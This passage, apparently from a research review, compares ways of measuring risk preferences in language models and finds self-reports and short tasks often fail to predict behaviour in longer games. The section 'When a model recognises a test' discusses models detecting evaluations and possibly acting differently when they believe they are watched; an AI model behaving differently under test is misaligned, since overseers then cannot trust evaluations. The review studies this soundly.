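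*AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically behave in everyday tasks and compared the answers with what they did in full runs. The answers matched the most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, against 33.3% for random guessing, which is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared each model's ratings of statements about itself with its choices in situations based on those statements. The link was inconsistent, and for several traits, the higher a model rated a statement, the less its choices generally supported it.

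Orderly preferences don't guarantee that task scores will predict behaviour either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking of outcomes predicted 94% of the new choices that seven models made between pairs of outcomes, but the paper's subtitle describes a gap between utility and behaviour. A model whose answers to a price list fit a utility curve almost perfectly could show the same gap.

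Some of the evidence is positive. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, they chose between two tasks and had to do the one they chose. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. The ratings and choices may have agreed because they concerned the same task, whereas a general question about risk has much less in common with a long run of bets.

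### When a model recognises a test

A short task might also fail to predict behaviour because the model treats a test differently from a job. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a paper by Needham and colleagues (2025) titled *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. A choice between a sure 9 tokens and a coin flip for 20 looks much more like an experiment than a customer's request, so a model would easily recognise it as a test.

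Recognising an economics experiment could make a model more or less willing to take risks. The model might calculate the expected value because that looks like the right answer, or it might act more cautiously because it expects someone to check for unsafe behaviour. Longer games don't necessarily avoid this problem. The poker prompt stated that the models were in a closed research simulation without real money, so that they wouldn't refuse to gamble. All six models received this message, so it can't explain the differences between them, but they might play differently if they believed the game was real.

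Researchers could measure how much the test setting affects a model's choices by presenting the same odds and payoffs once as a labelled experiment and once as part of an ordinary assignment. The vignettes in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* partly do this, although a model could recognise those as a test too.

### Cost, control and realism

The approaches have different strengths, and the more realistic ones generally give the researcher less control.

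| Approach | Cost for one model | Control over the odds | Realism | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | One answer per item | None | Low | Very large samples |
| Price list | 550 answers for each wording | Complete | Low | Plentiful |
| Slot machine | About 60,000 decisions for Llama-3.1-8B | Complete | Moderate, since losses carry over | Research on gamblers, but no matched players |
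| Poker | 3,000 hands at a six-seat table for each setting | Partial, since opponents affect the odds | Moderate, with opponents who react | Widely used measures, but no human players in the study |
| Inventory simulation | Many rounds with several agents | Partial, since orders affect one another | Higher, since it resembles a real job | Experiments with human teams |

Kocielnik and colleagues describe questionnaires as low-cost probes, and the table shows how much they can save. The slot machine is expensive to run, but it combines known odds with feedback, so a researcher can tell when a model is making a losing bet. Poker and inventory work are harder to interpret because a model may act boldly only because it has misjudged the cards or the demand. For a company deciding whether to deploy an agent, simulating the task the agent will do is probably worth the loss of experimental control,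 as long as nobody treats the result as a general risk score.

Some studies have tested the same models with more than one kind of measure. The studies of self-reports paired questionnaires with the card task or with lotteries, and found that the two were weakly linked within each model and somewhat more strongly linked between models. Mikaelson and colleagues paired bare gambles with vignettes, and Lee and colleagues paired the slot machine with the investment game. None of the studies described here gave the same set of models a standard short task, such as the BART or a price list, and then a long game or a simulated job.

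Comparing results across studies provides only weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that task scores predict behaviour in longer and more realistic settings. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio task, the small Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models showed nearly the same risk aversion, with β at 0.009 and 0.008. When the models chose their own bets in the slot machine game, Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 72% of games and Gemma-2-9B in 5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to risk-neutral on Mikaelson and colleagues' price list and among the more cautious players at poker, but a single model can't show whether the two measures rank models alike.

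A proper test would need more models than most of these studies used. Researchers would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between a short task and a long one, at the usual 5% significance level. Ouyang and colleagues have already run short tasks on 50 models, so the main obstacle is the cost of running the long games.
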